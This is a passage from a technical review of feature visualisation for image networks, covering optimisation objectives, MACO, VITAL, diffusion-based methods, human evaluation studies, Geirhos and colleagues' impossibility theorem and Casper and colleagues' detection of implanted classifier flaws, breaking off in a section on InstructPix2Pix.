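In a convolutional network, maximising one neuron changes only the part of the image that the neuron receives input from. Maximising a whole channel rewards the same pattern at every position, so copies of it fill the image. The repetition helps the reader recognise a texture but is misleading about how many objects the component needs. *Feature Visualization* uses the channel objective for most of its images. The DeepDream objective is the sum of the squared activations in a layer, and maximising it shows what the layer as a whole responds to.

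For classes, maximising the logit usually works better than maximising the probability, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest a mechanical reason. If *a*ᵢ is the logit of class *i* and *s*ᵢ its probability, the gradient of the probability is

∂*s*ᵢ/∂*x* = *s*ᵢ (∂*a*ᵢ/∂*x* − Σⱼ *s*ⱼ ∂*a*ⱼ/∂*x*).

With 1,000 classes and a starting image of noise, *s*ᵢ might be around 0.001, which shrinks the gradient a thousandfold at the start of the optimisation. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes the factor *s*ᵢ and keeps the term in brackets, and this has worked well in practice.

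The choice of objective also affects what the image means. An image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" may raise the logit for "impala" even more, because the two antelopes look alike. The log-probability subtracts the evidence for other classes, so maximising it favours features that distinguish hartebeests from those classes. Neither objective necessarily produces a typical member of the class. For example, a team of sled dogs can score higher on the husky logit than a single husky, as the exemplars for that logit showed.

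The same procedure works for groups of components. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the summed activation of several neurons that contribute to a prediction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) maximises the cosine similarity between a layer's activations and a direction that represents a concept such as "pool table". Simple ascent produced high-frequency artefacts in this case too, so the paper adds random transformations.

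### Components with several meanings

Optimisation usually returns one extreme image, and starting again from different noise often leads to nearly the same one. For example, every start for the two-input component ends at (0.6, 0.8), so restarting would never separate the car from the cat.

*Feature Visualization* therefore optimises several images together and adds a diversity term. For each image it computes a Gram matrix *G*, whose entry *G*ᵢⱼ is the product of the activations of channels *i* and *j*, summed over all positions. The term penalises the cosine similarity between the Gram matrices of every pair of images. A Gram matrix records which channels are active together but not where, so moving a pattern elsewhere in the image doesn't count as diversity. The diversity term exposed both the cat faces and the car bodies that InceptionV1's unit 4e:55 responds to.

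The term that rewards differences between the images can add unrelated details, such as eyes, and it does not divide a component's range where a person would. For a neuron that responds to balls, a person might want a football in one image and a golf ball in another, but the term does not separate them cleanly. Nguyen and colleagues add that nobody knows how different the images should be, or how to measure the difference.

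They also list other ways to get variety, such as sorting training images into clusters and starting the optimisation from each cluster's average image, or maximising two class scores at once. Maximising "candle" together with "castle" gives something like a castle on fire, while "candle" with "piano" gives a candle on a piano. Both images activate the candle output strongly, but the researcher has to decide which classes to pair with it.

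### What changes for vision transformers

Most of these recipes were developed for convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers, and exchanges information between patches at every layer. In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) maximise the obvious counterpart of a channel, which is one entry of that list summed over all the patches. They penalise total variation, jitter the image, add noise, and randomly rescale and shift its colours.

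Ghiasi and colleagues' results depended heavily on which entries they chose. Optimising for entries in the keys, queries and values, the lists that control how patches exchange information, produced noise in both early and late layers. Optimising for entries in the feed-forward blocks, which process each patch separately, produced recognisable pictures. In the model they studied most, the feed-forward lists have 3,072 entries and the other lists have 768. They suspect that the shorter lists pack many concepts into each entry, but the two kinds of list differ in more than length.

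In the early layers of a convolutional network, the activation at each position depends only on a small region of the image, whereas every patch in a transformer can draw on the whole image from the first layer. Ghiasi and colleagues nevertheless found that activations stay tied to the relevant patches until the last layer. For example, one optimised image resembled gravel. The top exemplar for the same feature showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the feature was active on the pebbles but not on the lizard.

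Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the Fourier recipe fails on transformers and very deep convolutional networks, however many transformations they added. They produced images for every ImageNet class from a vision transformer and averaged the strengths of the waves. The fine waves were much stronger than in real photographs, a difference they had not seen with older networks such as VGG. Favouring coarse waves apparently delays the noise but does not prevent it.

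### Generator networks and the price of a strong prior

A researcher can also learn the image prior from data, as Anh Nguyen, Alexey Dosovitskiy and their co-authors did in 2016 with DGN-AM. They trained a generator network *G* to turn a code *h* of 4,096 numbers into a picture that looks like an ImageNet photograph, then searched for the code that maximises *f*(*G*(*h*)). During the search, they passed the gradient back through the component's network and then the generator, and changed only the code. Every candidate is a picture the generator can produce, so its parts fit together much better than those of an image optimised pixel by pixel.

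The drawback shows up in a small extension of the two-input component. Add a third input, grass, with weight 0, so *w* = (3, 4, 0) and grass has no effect on *f*. Let the prior penalise the distance from a typical photograph *m* = (0, 0, 1), which contains plenty of grass. The best image is then

*x*\* = *m* + *w*/(2λ).

For λ = 2.5 this is (0.6, 0.8, 1), and for the stronger prior λ = 25 it is (0.06, 0.08, 1). Both pictures contain the full amount of grass. As λ grows, the component's share of the picture shrinks until the result is a typical photograph. *Feature Visualization* describes the same trade-off as a spectrum from unconstrained optimisation to dataset examples.

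Researchers can partly test whether a particular generator has this problem. Nguyen and colleagues describe a network trained on images with swapped colour channels. The generator had learned from normal photographs, yet the images it produced for this network showed the swapped colours. It could also produce blurry or cut-up images for networks trained on such images. So this prior was flexible enough to reveal at least some features that differ from ordinary photographs. However, these tests cover global changes of colour and texture, so they provide little evidence about whether the grass under a dog comes from the generator.

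In one case the strong prior helped because it left out an object named in the caption. The researchers searched for images that would make a captioning model write that a bird is sitting on a branch, and got branches with no bird. They then used Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the model still mentioned it. This confirmed what the optimised images had suggested, that branches alone were enough to make the model mention a bird.

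DGN-AM's images were not varied enough, and resembled the nine real images with the highest activations. A later version by some of the same researchers added a better prior for the codes and a little random noise at each step, which made the images more diverse.

### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Fel and colleagues wanted realistic images without a generator whose contribution nobody can separate out. Their method, MACO, starts from the same waves as the Fourier recipe. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets all the magnitudes *r* to their averages over ImageNet and optimises only the phases φ:

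φ\* = argmax over φ of the average of *f*(τ(*F*⁻¹(*r e*^(*i*φ)))).

Here *F*⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, and the average runs over random transformations τ. MACO needs only two transformations: added noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. It also needs no λ, because the fine waves cannot grow. Fel and colleagues justify optimising only the phase with experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase.

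If a component is linear and its weights have magnitude *W*ₖ and phase θₖ at wave *k*, that wave contributes an amount proportional to *r*ₖ*W*ₖ cos(φₖ − θₖ) to the activation. The activation is highest when φₖ = θₖ for every wave. The optimised image therefore takes its phases from the component and its magnitudes from ImageNet, even for waves where the component's weights are close to zero.

MACO mostly scored better than the Fourier recipe. Fel and colleagues made images for 500 ImageNet classes from each of three networks, then showed them to six other classifiers. For images made from ResNetV2, a deep convolutional network, the classifiers chose the right label 82% to 97% of the time with MACO and 20% to 64% with the Fourier recipe. For the standard vision transformer, they did so 48% to 84% of the time with MACO and 25% to 62% with the Fourier recipe. MACO improved the Fréchet inception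 distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images is from real photographs, by much less, from 318 to 313 on ResNetV2 and from 258 to 242 on the transformer.

The most useful result here comes from removing parts of the methods one after another. The network was FlexiViT, another vision transformer.

| Version | FID (lower is more realistic) | Class logit reached |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 208.1 | 5.05 |
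| MACO without crops | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| MACO without crops or noise | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier recipe | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier recipe without transformations | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Each time Fel and colleagues loosened the constraints, the logit rose and the images became less realistic. But MACO produces both higher logits and more realistic images than the full Fourier recipe, so a well-chosen constraint can make images more realistic without lowering the logit.

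MACO's fixed magnitudes do not guarantee a natural image, since the natural magnitudes and random phases it starts with combine to look like cloudy noise. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, which uses MACO, therefore overstates the case when it says that the fixed magnitudes keep the image within the distribution of natural images. Fel and colleagues are more careful, saying that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well and that revealing a spurious feature may require departing from the natural spectrum. For instance, a component that responds to a fine, regular mesh needs one strong fine wave, which MACO cannot produce.

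*Feature Accentuation* (2024) found a related limit of MACO when it started from a real photograph instead of noise and fixed the magnitudes to those of the photograph. The results were slightly noisier and had less contrast than the Fourier version's, and the paper concludes that MACO is over-constrained for this use.

### VITAL: matching the statistics of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image to match the distribution of activations that about 50 reference images produce in several layers, rather than to maximise the activation of the target class or neuron. For a class, the references are random training images of that class. For an inner neuron, they are the patches of training images that activate it most, with at most one patch from each image.

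VITAL matches activations one channel at a time, by sorting them. Suppose a channel has the activations (5, 1, 9) at three positions of the new image and (2, 4, 3) in a reference image. VITAL sorts the reference values into 2, 3, 4 and assigns them by rank, so the position with the lowest activation gets 2, the middle one 3 and the highest 4. The target is therefore (3, 2, 4), and the loss is the mean squared difference, (4 + 1 + 25)/3 = 10. With several reference images, VITAL first averages their sorted values. If a "dog's eye" channel is strongly active at two positions in real photographs, an image with twenty eyes gets a large loss, which is how VITAL avoids the repeated fragments that other methods produce.

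To avoid copying the background of the reference images, VITAL weights the activations it matches for inner neurons. It multiplies each activation by a relevance score from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that traces the neuron's activation back through the earlier layers. For example, the references for a neuron that responds to animal ears might all contain grass, which would activate the grass channels in every image. These channels get little weight if they contribute nothing to the neuron's activation. VITAL also applies small penalties on total variation and large pixel values.

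Görgün and colleagues compared the methods on five networks. For ResNet50 class images, the results were:

| Measure | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 assigns the intended class | 29.4% | 99.9% | – |
| FID (lower is more realistic) | 360.7 | 58.8 | – |
| CLIP picks the intended class | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |

ViT-L-32, a large vision transformer, assigned the intended class to 89.6% of the images VITAL synthesised from it, and CLIP did so for 56.0%. For MACO's images, the figures were 24.9% and 17.5%. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to synthesise an image for a class, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and two to three minutes to synthesise one for an inner neuron.

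The table may not be a reliable ranking of explanations. VITAL is designed to match features of real photographs, which partly explains its good FID, as Görgün and colleagues acknowledge. The figures for MACO also look suspiciously low. Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised at least 82% of MACO's images for a similar ResNet, but in the table even the network whose logit MACO maximised recognised only 29%. The two teams used somewhat different networks and settings, which matter a great deal. When Görgün and colleagues raised the resolution of MACO's images from 224 to 1,024 pixels, the figure fell to 2.1%.

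For 90 inner neurons of ResNet50, they also compared how strongly the synthesised images and the neuron's top 50 real images activate it. A score of 0.5 means that the two sets are equally strong overall. VITAL scored 0.56 and MACO 0.26, so MACO's images usually activated the neuron less than the real images did, even though MACO is meant to maximise activation. The constraints can evidently reduce activation so much that a search through photographs finds images that activate the neuron more strongly.

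VITAL's greater weakness, arguably, is that it depends on the dataset again. Its picture of an inner neuron is a composite of the neuron's exemplars, so it has the same gaps. For the invented component from the previous section, which responds to cat faces and car fronts, the top 50 images would include about one car. For polysemantic neurons, Görgün and colleagues can cluster a larger pool of 1,000 patches, nearly half of which would be cars in this case. But clustering would not help with CLIP's *Star Wars* unit if the references came from ImageNet, whereas the images from ordinary optimisation did suggest *Star Wars*.

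Relevance scores can make an image more faithful to what the network relies on but harder for people to recognise. When Görgün and colleagues applied them to the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the image showed mainly the cap, which the network relies on. Without the scores, the image also showed the stem and was easier to recognise as a mushroom. They also report that their method fails on complicated scenes such as "ambulance", loses local detail in a Persian cat, and produces images for ViT-L-32 that don't clearly show some classes at all, such as "scorpion".

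### Searching with a diffusion model

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compare raw channels with SAE features from the same layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that generates pictures by removing noise over many steps. They optimise the latent, the compressed version of an image that the model works on, and decode it into a picture at the end. This is about ten times faster than optimising pixels. They penalise latent values beyond ±3 because such values were rare in the decoder's training.

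The starting point mattered most. The method generates a first picture while amplifying the chosen feature, then starts the optimisation from that picture. Without this step, SAE features and raw channels both gave only high-frequency noise. With it, one SAE feature produced human figures at two of the three denoising steps tested, and another produced diagonal strokes across the frame. That second feature's exemplars shared a diagonal composition but no object or texture, which is easy to miss from the photographs alone. A raw channel gave a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and fur.

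The pictures seem to support Szokalski and Modrzejewski's conclusion that SAE features are easier to interpret, but their argument has a gap. They take the jumbled channel's activation of 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, as a sign that the optimisation had found an adversarial peak. Yet they count the diagonal feature's activation of 10.6, against a normal maximum of 3 to 4, as strong evidence for their interpretation. Both activations are far outside the normal range, so activation cannot distinguish a good image from a bad one. They also chose the regularisers by eye. For one feature, stronger settings turned a muddy texture into something like a cable, which agreed with its exemplars. But this agreement is not independent evidence if a researcher adjusts the regularisers until the image looks right.

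The optimised image can retain much of the starting image. For the human-figure feature, optimisation at the third denoising step produced a plain image much like the starting one, with an activation of only 1.8, compared with 6.7 at the best step. An easy way to catch this is to compare the final image with the starting one and check how much the activation has risen.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) optimises the words of a prompt instead. The language model BERT fills in the gaps in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, and an image classifier scores the image. Because words are discrete, DEXTER uses an approximation, the Gumbel-softmax, to pass gradients from the classifier back to a small set of adjustable numbers that steer BERT's choice of words. Those gradients were too weak alone, so DEXTER also records the words that have worked best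 on average and learns to predict them. This raised its average score, which is roughly the percentage of generated images that activate the target class, from 12 to 75. The search takes about ten minutes per class.

Using only the class name as the prompt scored 65, compared with 75 for the method. For classes that the classifier recognises by the object itself, the gain was negligible, from 86.4 to 87.9. For classes where it relies on incidental cues, the score rose from 43 to 63, although the results varied widely between classes. The method seems most useful where the class name is a poor guide to what the classifier responds to.

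A prompt search also uses the strongest prior of all, since Stable Diffusion turns every prompt into a full scene. Carnemolla and colleagues tested for bias by starting the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the search consistently recovered the right features. However, this test doesn't show which parts of the finished pictures affect the classifier, because Stable Diffusion would add long grass around a tiger whether or not the grass raises the score.

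## How far optimised images can be trusted

By 2020 many papers used feature visualisations as evidence of what the inner parts of image models respond to, but nobody had tested whether the images help people predict what those parts will do. Later tests gave fairly discouraging results, although most of them concern ordinary photographs, and other inputs matter too.

### Predicting which photograph activates a channel

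Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first of these tests on channels of InceptionV1, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it as little as possible. These reference images were either all photographs or all optimised with the method from *Feature Visualization*. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one that activated the channel more.

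Without reference images, people did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With optimised images, the ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials. With photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline, they reached 92%, answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident. In a second experiment with 23 people, the scores were 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. The score for optimised images is therefore rather uncertain, but it was lower than the score for photographs in both experiments.

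Borowski and colleagues tested several possible explanations. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't. Channels chosen because their optimised images looked especially clear gave slightly higher scores than randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. People did score higher when they saw more reference images. With a single strongly activating image, they scored 64% if it was optimised and 73% if it was a photograph. The full set of 18 images added 8 points for optimised images and 18 for photographs, so extra photographs seem to add more new information than extra optimised images.

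The comparison arguably favours photographs, because the two images participants chose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that these explanations are mainly meant to account for behaviour on natural inputs. That seems fair, but participants can also score well in this task without knowing what causes the activation. If the reference photographs all show dogs on grass, and only one of the two new photographs does, the choice is easy whether the channel responds to the dog or to the grass.

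### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

*Feature Visualization* argued that optimisation separates the causes of an activation from things that only occur alongside them. If so, people who have seen the optimised images should be good at predicting how hiding part of a picture changes the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 crowd workers. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square covered. They placed one square where it left the activation lowest and the other where it left it highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

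People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, and people who saw nine optimised images were right about 67% of the time. Three alternatives worked about as well, at 66% to 67%: nine photographs, five photographs mixed with four optimised images, and photographs blurred everywhere except for one important patch. The optimised images helped people understand causes a little, but no more than photographs did.

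That small gain looks less impressive next to rules that use no information about the channel. One such rule, always choosing the copy in which the photograph's main object is still visible, scores 63%. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

Combining optimised images with exemplars brought no benefit in this task, although the usual defence of feature visualisation is that researchers should combine the two. But participants given the mixed set still saw only nine images, so each optimised image replaced a photograph. They also could not form a hypothesis and check it against further images, which is how *Feature Visualization* used the two together for the neuron that turned out to respond to fur. The squares had a fixed size, so they could not always cover exactly the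 part that mattered. People tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation.

### Larger and newer models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to nine models. They ranged from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old and had 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, which had 89 million. Two of the models were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. There was some reason to expect newer models to be easier to understand, because a larger network has more units for each property and so might rely less on superposition. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers.

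With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every model. Scores were no higher for models with more weights or more training data, and were slightly lower for ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than for InceptionV1. These photographs came from opposite ends of each unit's activation range, and accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme ones.

Photographs again helped more than optimised images in every model for which the researchers compared the two. They did not use the available method for vision transformers, by Ghiasi and colleagues, because one of its steps seemed hard to justify. For each of the other models, they adjusted the number of optimisation steps and the strength of the diversity term so that the images would activate their units to a similar degree. Even so, optimised images tended to be less helpful for models that classified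 more accurately.

Part of the trouble with optimised images is probably adversarial noise that the usual recipe, developed largely on InceptionV1, fails to remove for other models. Optimised images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, and only InceptionV1's were as helpful. But photographs were far more helpful than optimised images for the robust network too, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

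### Comparing how a network processes the two kinds of image

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) compared activations inside the network instead of asking people. If an optimised image for "cat" shows what makes InceptionV1 recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do, in the middle of the network as well as at the end. They tested images optimised for classes because photographs of the same class are the obvious comparison. For an inner unit, they would first have had to decide which photographs it responds to.

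They chose ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten optimised images for each, and discarded photographs that the network misclassified. To compare two images, they ranked all of a layer's activations for each image from lowest to highest and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used samples.

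A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because any two images will share some activity. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled it in each layer:

normalised similarity = (*s*ᵥ − *s*ₒ) / (*s*ₛ − *s*ₒ)

Here *s*ᵥ is the average correlation between photographs of a class and optimised images for that class, *s*ₛ is the average between photographs of the same class, and *s*ₒ is the average between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.32, 0.40 and 0.30, the normalised similarity would be 0.02/0.10 = 0.2. A value of 1 would mean that the network processes an optimised image of a cat as it processes another photograph of a cat, and a value of 0 that the optimised image is no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza is.

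The normalised similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. The rise is weak evidence that the images can be trusted, since the optimisation directly maximised a unit in the last layer.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. Their test raises serious doubts, but it covers only one network, ten classes and one way of making the images, which is too narrow to support that conclusion. An image that isolated the cause of an activation would probably also score below 1, because it would leave out the sofas and gardens that photographs of cats have in common. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features such as colours may differ, but argue that the similarity should still be high in layers that respond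 to parts of objects. This is the more convincing part of their case. In layers where *s*ₛ and *s*ₒ are nearly equal, the formula divides by a small number, so they left out the few layers where the difference was below 0.01.

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether optimised images fail simply because they are unfamiliar to the network. They recomputed the two baselines with photographs from other datasets, including NINCO, whose objects belong to no ImageNet class. Through most of the network, photographs of the same NINCO class were still much more similar to each other than ImageNet photographs were to optimised images. A moderate change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result. But optimised images are surely much further from ImageNet than any set of photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open the possibility that this larger difference explains it.

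An image could pass the layer-by-layer test and still mislead. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and all the cows in the training data stand on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass, but viewers could not tell from it that the cow is irrelevant. *VITAL* makes an image's activations in several layers match those of real photographs, and would probably do well on the test for that reason alone. A high score would therefore not be independent evidence that its images are better explanations. Görgün and colleagues also report a user study to support their claim that VITAL's images are easier to understand than earlier ones. A stricter requirement would be that the images help people predict activations better than the reference photographs do. No one seems to have published a replication of the layer-by-layer test on newer networks.

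Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining it with other methods such as exemplars. *Feature Visualization*, written by the method's developers, had already warned that the technique alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. More recently, *Probing the Probes* combined optimised images with exemplars. Its optimised images for concepts such as "boat" and "horse" could be hard to interpret, but they showed exaggerated features of the concepts and were consistent with the exemplars. That agreement is reassuring, though someone who already knows that an image represents a horse will find it easier to see a horse in it.

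### What a maximum and a minimum reveal about other values

Better optimisation might produce images that pass every such test. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also consider an ideal case, in which a researcher knows a component's exact maximum *f*ₘₐₓ and minimum *f*ₘᵢₙ, and an input that produces each. They ask how well the researcher can then predict *f*(*x*) for other inputs.

A researcher could predict the midpoint, (*f*ₘₐₓ + *f*ₘᵢₙ)/2, for every input. Since all activations lie between the two extremes, this prediction is never wrong by more than (*f*ₘₐₓ − *f*ₘᵢₙ)/2. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without strong assumptions about *f*, no method can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any rule that predicts activations from the extremes, there is a function with those same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least (*f*ₘₐₓ − *f*ₘᵢₙ)/2 at some input.

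A simple version of their proof uses two components that respond to fur. Let *x* be the share of the picture that fur covers, from 0 to 1:

- *f*₁(*x*) is 0 up to *x* = 0.5, then rises in a straight line as 20*x* − 10.
- *f*₂(*x*) rises as 20*x* up to *x* = 0.5, then stays at 10.

| *x* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁(*x*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| *f*₂(*x*) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

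Both components have a minimum of 0 when there is no fur and a maximum of 10 when fur fills the picture, so a researcher could see the same two images for both. But when fur covers half the picture, one component is at its minimum and the other at its maximum. A prediction of 5 is wrong by 5 in either case. A prediction of 7 is closer for *f*₂ but wrong by 7 for *f*₁. The researcher can't even tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. (The flat stretches mean that several inputs share the same extreme value. Tilting them very slightly would remove the ties and change the numbers only a little.)

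The proof covers many kinds of function because *f*₁ and *f*₂ are simple. Both are piecewise linear and never decrease, so knowing that *f* has these properties would not help. A neural network can compute either function exactly. Each is also the best possible fit to some set of training data, so knowing that *f* is a trained network doesn't help unless the researcher also knows something about the data.

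Stronger assumptions sometimes do help:

- If *f* is constant, or a straight line in one input, the extremes determine it completely.
- If *f* has a known maximum slope, it depends on the slope. In the fur example, a limit of 10 leaves only the straight line 10*x*, so every value follows. A limit of 20 allows both *f*₁ and *f*₂.
- If *f* is convex, meaning that it curves upwards or is straight, the theorem rules out only guarantees better than a quarter of the range, instead of half. It is still impossible to tell in general whether a value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

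Knowing where a linear function of several inputs reaches its maximum and minimum, and its values there, is usually not enough to determine its values elsewhere. For example, let *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between 0 and 1. The functions 10*x*₁ and 10 − 10*x*₂ both reach their maximum of 10 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first gives 10 and the second gives 0.

This failure depends on limiting each input separately. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make linear functions predictable, as the two-input component from the previous section shows. When its input had to stay in the unit ball, the optimum was (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 5. A researcher who knows that the component is a weighted sum of its inputs can multiply the optimum by the activation to recover the weights, (3, 4), and then calculate the activation for any other input. In this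 case the constraint makes the optimised input more informative, although a real network is not a weighted sum of its pixels.

### Applying the theorem to trained networks

The theorem concerns the input with the worst prediction, and most predictions may be much better. If all values of *x* are equally common in the fur example, guessing the straight line 10*x* gives an average error of 2.5 for either component, and the midpoint guess gives 3.75. But predictions can also be poor on average if the components change more abruptly. If *f*₁ stayed at 0 until *x* = 0.99 and *f*₂ reached 10 by *x* = 0.01, any guess would have an average error of at least 4.95 for one of them.

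The theorem also concerns worst-case functions, which training may rarely produce. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but say that nobody knows how often this happens.

In the human experiments, people who saw only optimised images picked the right photograph 72% to 82% of the time for channels of a trained network. Geirhos and colleagues do not think this contradicts their argument, because for every function that people predict correctly there is another with the same extremes that they would get wrong. Such functions do exist, but people did well on average across many channels, including randomly chosen ones. The misleading functions must therefore be less common in InceptionV1 than the helpful ones, at least for photographs near the ends of a channel's range. The experiments provide much less evidence about the middle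 of the range, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ differ most.

Geirhos and colleagues tested a related prediction, that units closer to linear should be easier to understand. They used 84 InceptionV1 units for which the 2023 experiment had measured human accuracy. Starting from the photographs that activated each unit most strongly, they optimised the image further and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to have higher human scores (the correlation between angle and score was −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole optimisation path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with the scores (0.02). They describe this as very preliminary, and it is hard to conclude much when only one of the two measures supports the prediction.

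The same reasoning limits what exemplars can show on their own, since two functions can agree on the five or ten inputs that activate a component most and differ elsewhere. Exemplars pass the layer-by-layer test, but only because they are photographs.

Outside auditors have another reason for caution, because Geirhos and colleagues show that a model's owner can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

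### Finding flaws that the dataset does not contain

In all the human experiments above, participants had to predict responses to ImageNet photographs. Synthesis might also reveal responses to things missing from the available data, as with CLIP's *Star Wars* unit. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this use in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by implanting 12 flaws in a ResNet50 classifier. Each flaw associated a particular trigger with a wrong label, so the researchers knew what a good tool should find.

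Four triggers were small pictures added to a photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network label almost any image "bullfrog". Another four were styles that changed the look of the whole image, such as wood grain. The last four were ordinary objects already in the scene, so a photograph containing a fork might be labelled "cicada". Some flaws needed a combination, such as a green star on a picture of a wallet. The small pictures produced the wrong label in 92% to 98% of cases and the styles in 82% to 100%, but the ordinary objects in only 31% to 43%. The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so the flaws would have been hard to notice with a normal test set.

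Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a trigger. Most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector, which just marks outlines. The researchers then tested seven existing synthesis methods, which had to produce the trigger without any example of it, and measured how much the results helped people identify it. Four of the seven were versions of feature visualisation. Two maximised the output for the wrong label, and two maximised inner neurons that contributed to that output.

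Casper and colleagues conclude that the synthesis tools achieved more than the attribution methods while using less information, but still had much room for improvement. The best of the seven on average adjusts the code of an image generator to produce a patch that causes the wrong label when added to a photograph. This differs from standard feature visualisation, so the evidence for synthesis in general is better than the evidence for the optimised images tested in the human experiments.

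The experiment is also a limited guide to faults that arise by accident, because networks tend to learn implanted associations especially strongly, which probably makes them easier to find. Exemplars might also reveal some of the 12 triggers. Forks and apples appear in ordinary photographs, so someone who searched far enough down the exemplars for "cicada" might notice the forks, although real cicadas would probably fill the top of the list. The emoji and the wood-grain style are better examples of triggers that only synthesis could reveal.

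Even when a synthetic image is recognisable, the object people recognise may not be what affects the network. If an image looks like a fork and raises the "cicada" score, the cause might be the fork or a pattern in the image that people do not notice. Casper and colleagues give this as one reason for developing SNAFUE, a method that searches for natural images to paste into photographs instead of synthesising new patterns. If pasting in a photograph of a real fork also changes the label to "cicada", a hidden pattern left by the optimisation can't be the cause.

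## Generating and editing images from written instructions

A researcher can test a component on images generated from written prompts. This avoids one problem with optimised images, because the pixels are not adjusted to raise the component's activation. Given the prompt "a dog on a leash", a generative model draws the scene, and the researcher measures the activation. An editing model can then remove the leash, and the researcher can compare the activations on the two images.

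### How the models make and change a picture

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, describe the design behind Stable Diffusion. An encoder compresses each training image into a latent. If it shrinks height and width by a factor of 8, a 512 by 512 picture becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions. Training adds random noise ε to the latent, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent *z*ₜ, the noise level *t* and the caption *y*. If ε̂ is the prediction, training minimises the average of

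|ε − ε̂(*z*ₜ, *t*, *y*)|².

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes some of the predicted noise at each of many steps, and decodes the final latent into pixels. The caption influences every step through cross-attention, in which the network computes how relevant each word is to each position in the latent and mixes in information from the words accordingly. A number called the seed determines the starting noise, so the same caption with a new seed gives a different picture.

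It is hard to get a matched pair of images from two prompts. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) point out in *InstructPix2Pix* that "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat" may produce completely different cats. If a component responds more to the second picture, the reason could be the colour, the pose or the background.

Brooks and colleagues therefore trained a model that starts from an existing image. They wrote 700 editing instructions by hand, each with captions for the image before and after the edit, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them to produce over 450,000 more. Stable Diffusion turned the captions into pairs of images, sharing some attention weights between the two images in each pair to make them similar. A CLIP-based filter kept the pairs whose images differed in the way their captions did. The editing model learned from these pairs to produce the second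 image, given the first image and the instruction.

When the editor runs, it combines three predictions of the noise at every step. If *I* is the original image, *T* the instruction and ∅ a blank in place of either, the combination is

ε̂(∅, ∅) + *s*₁[ε̂(*I*, ∅) − ε̂(∅, ∅)] + *s*₂[ε̂(*I*, *T*) − ε̂(*I*, ∅)].

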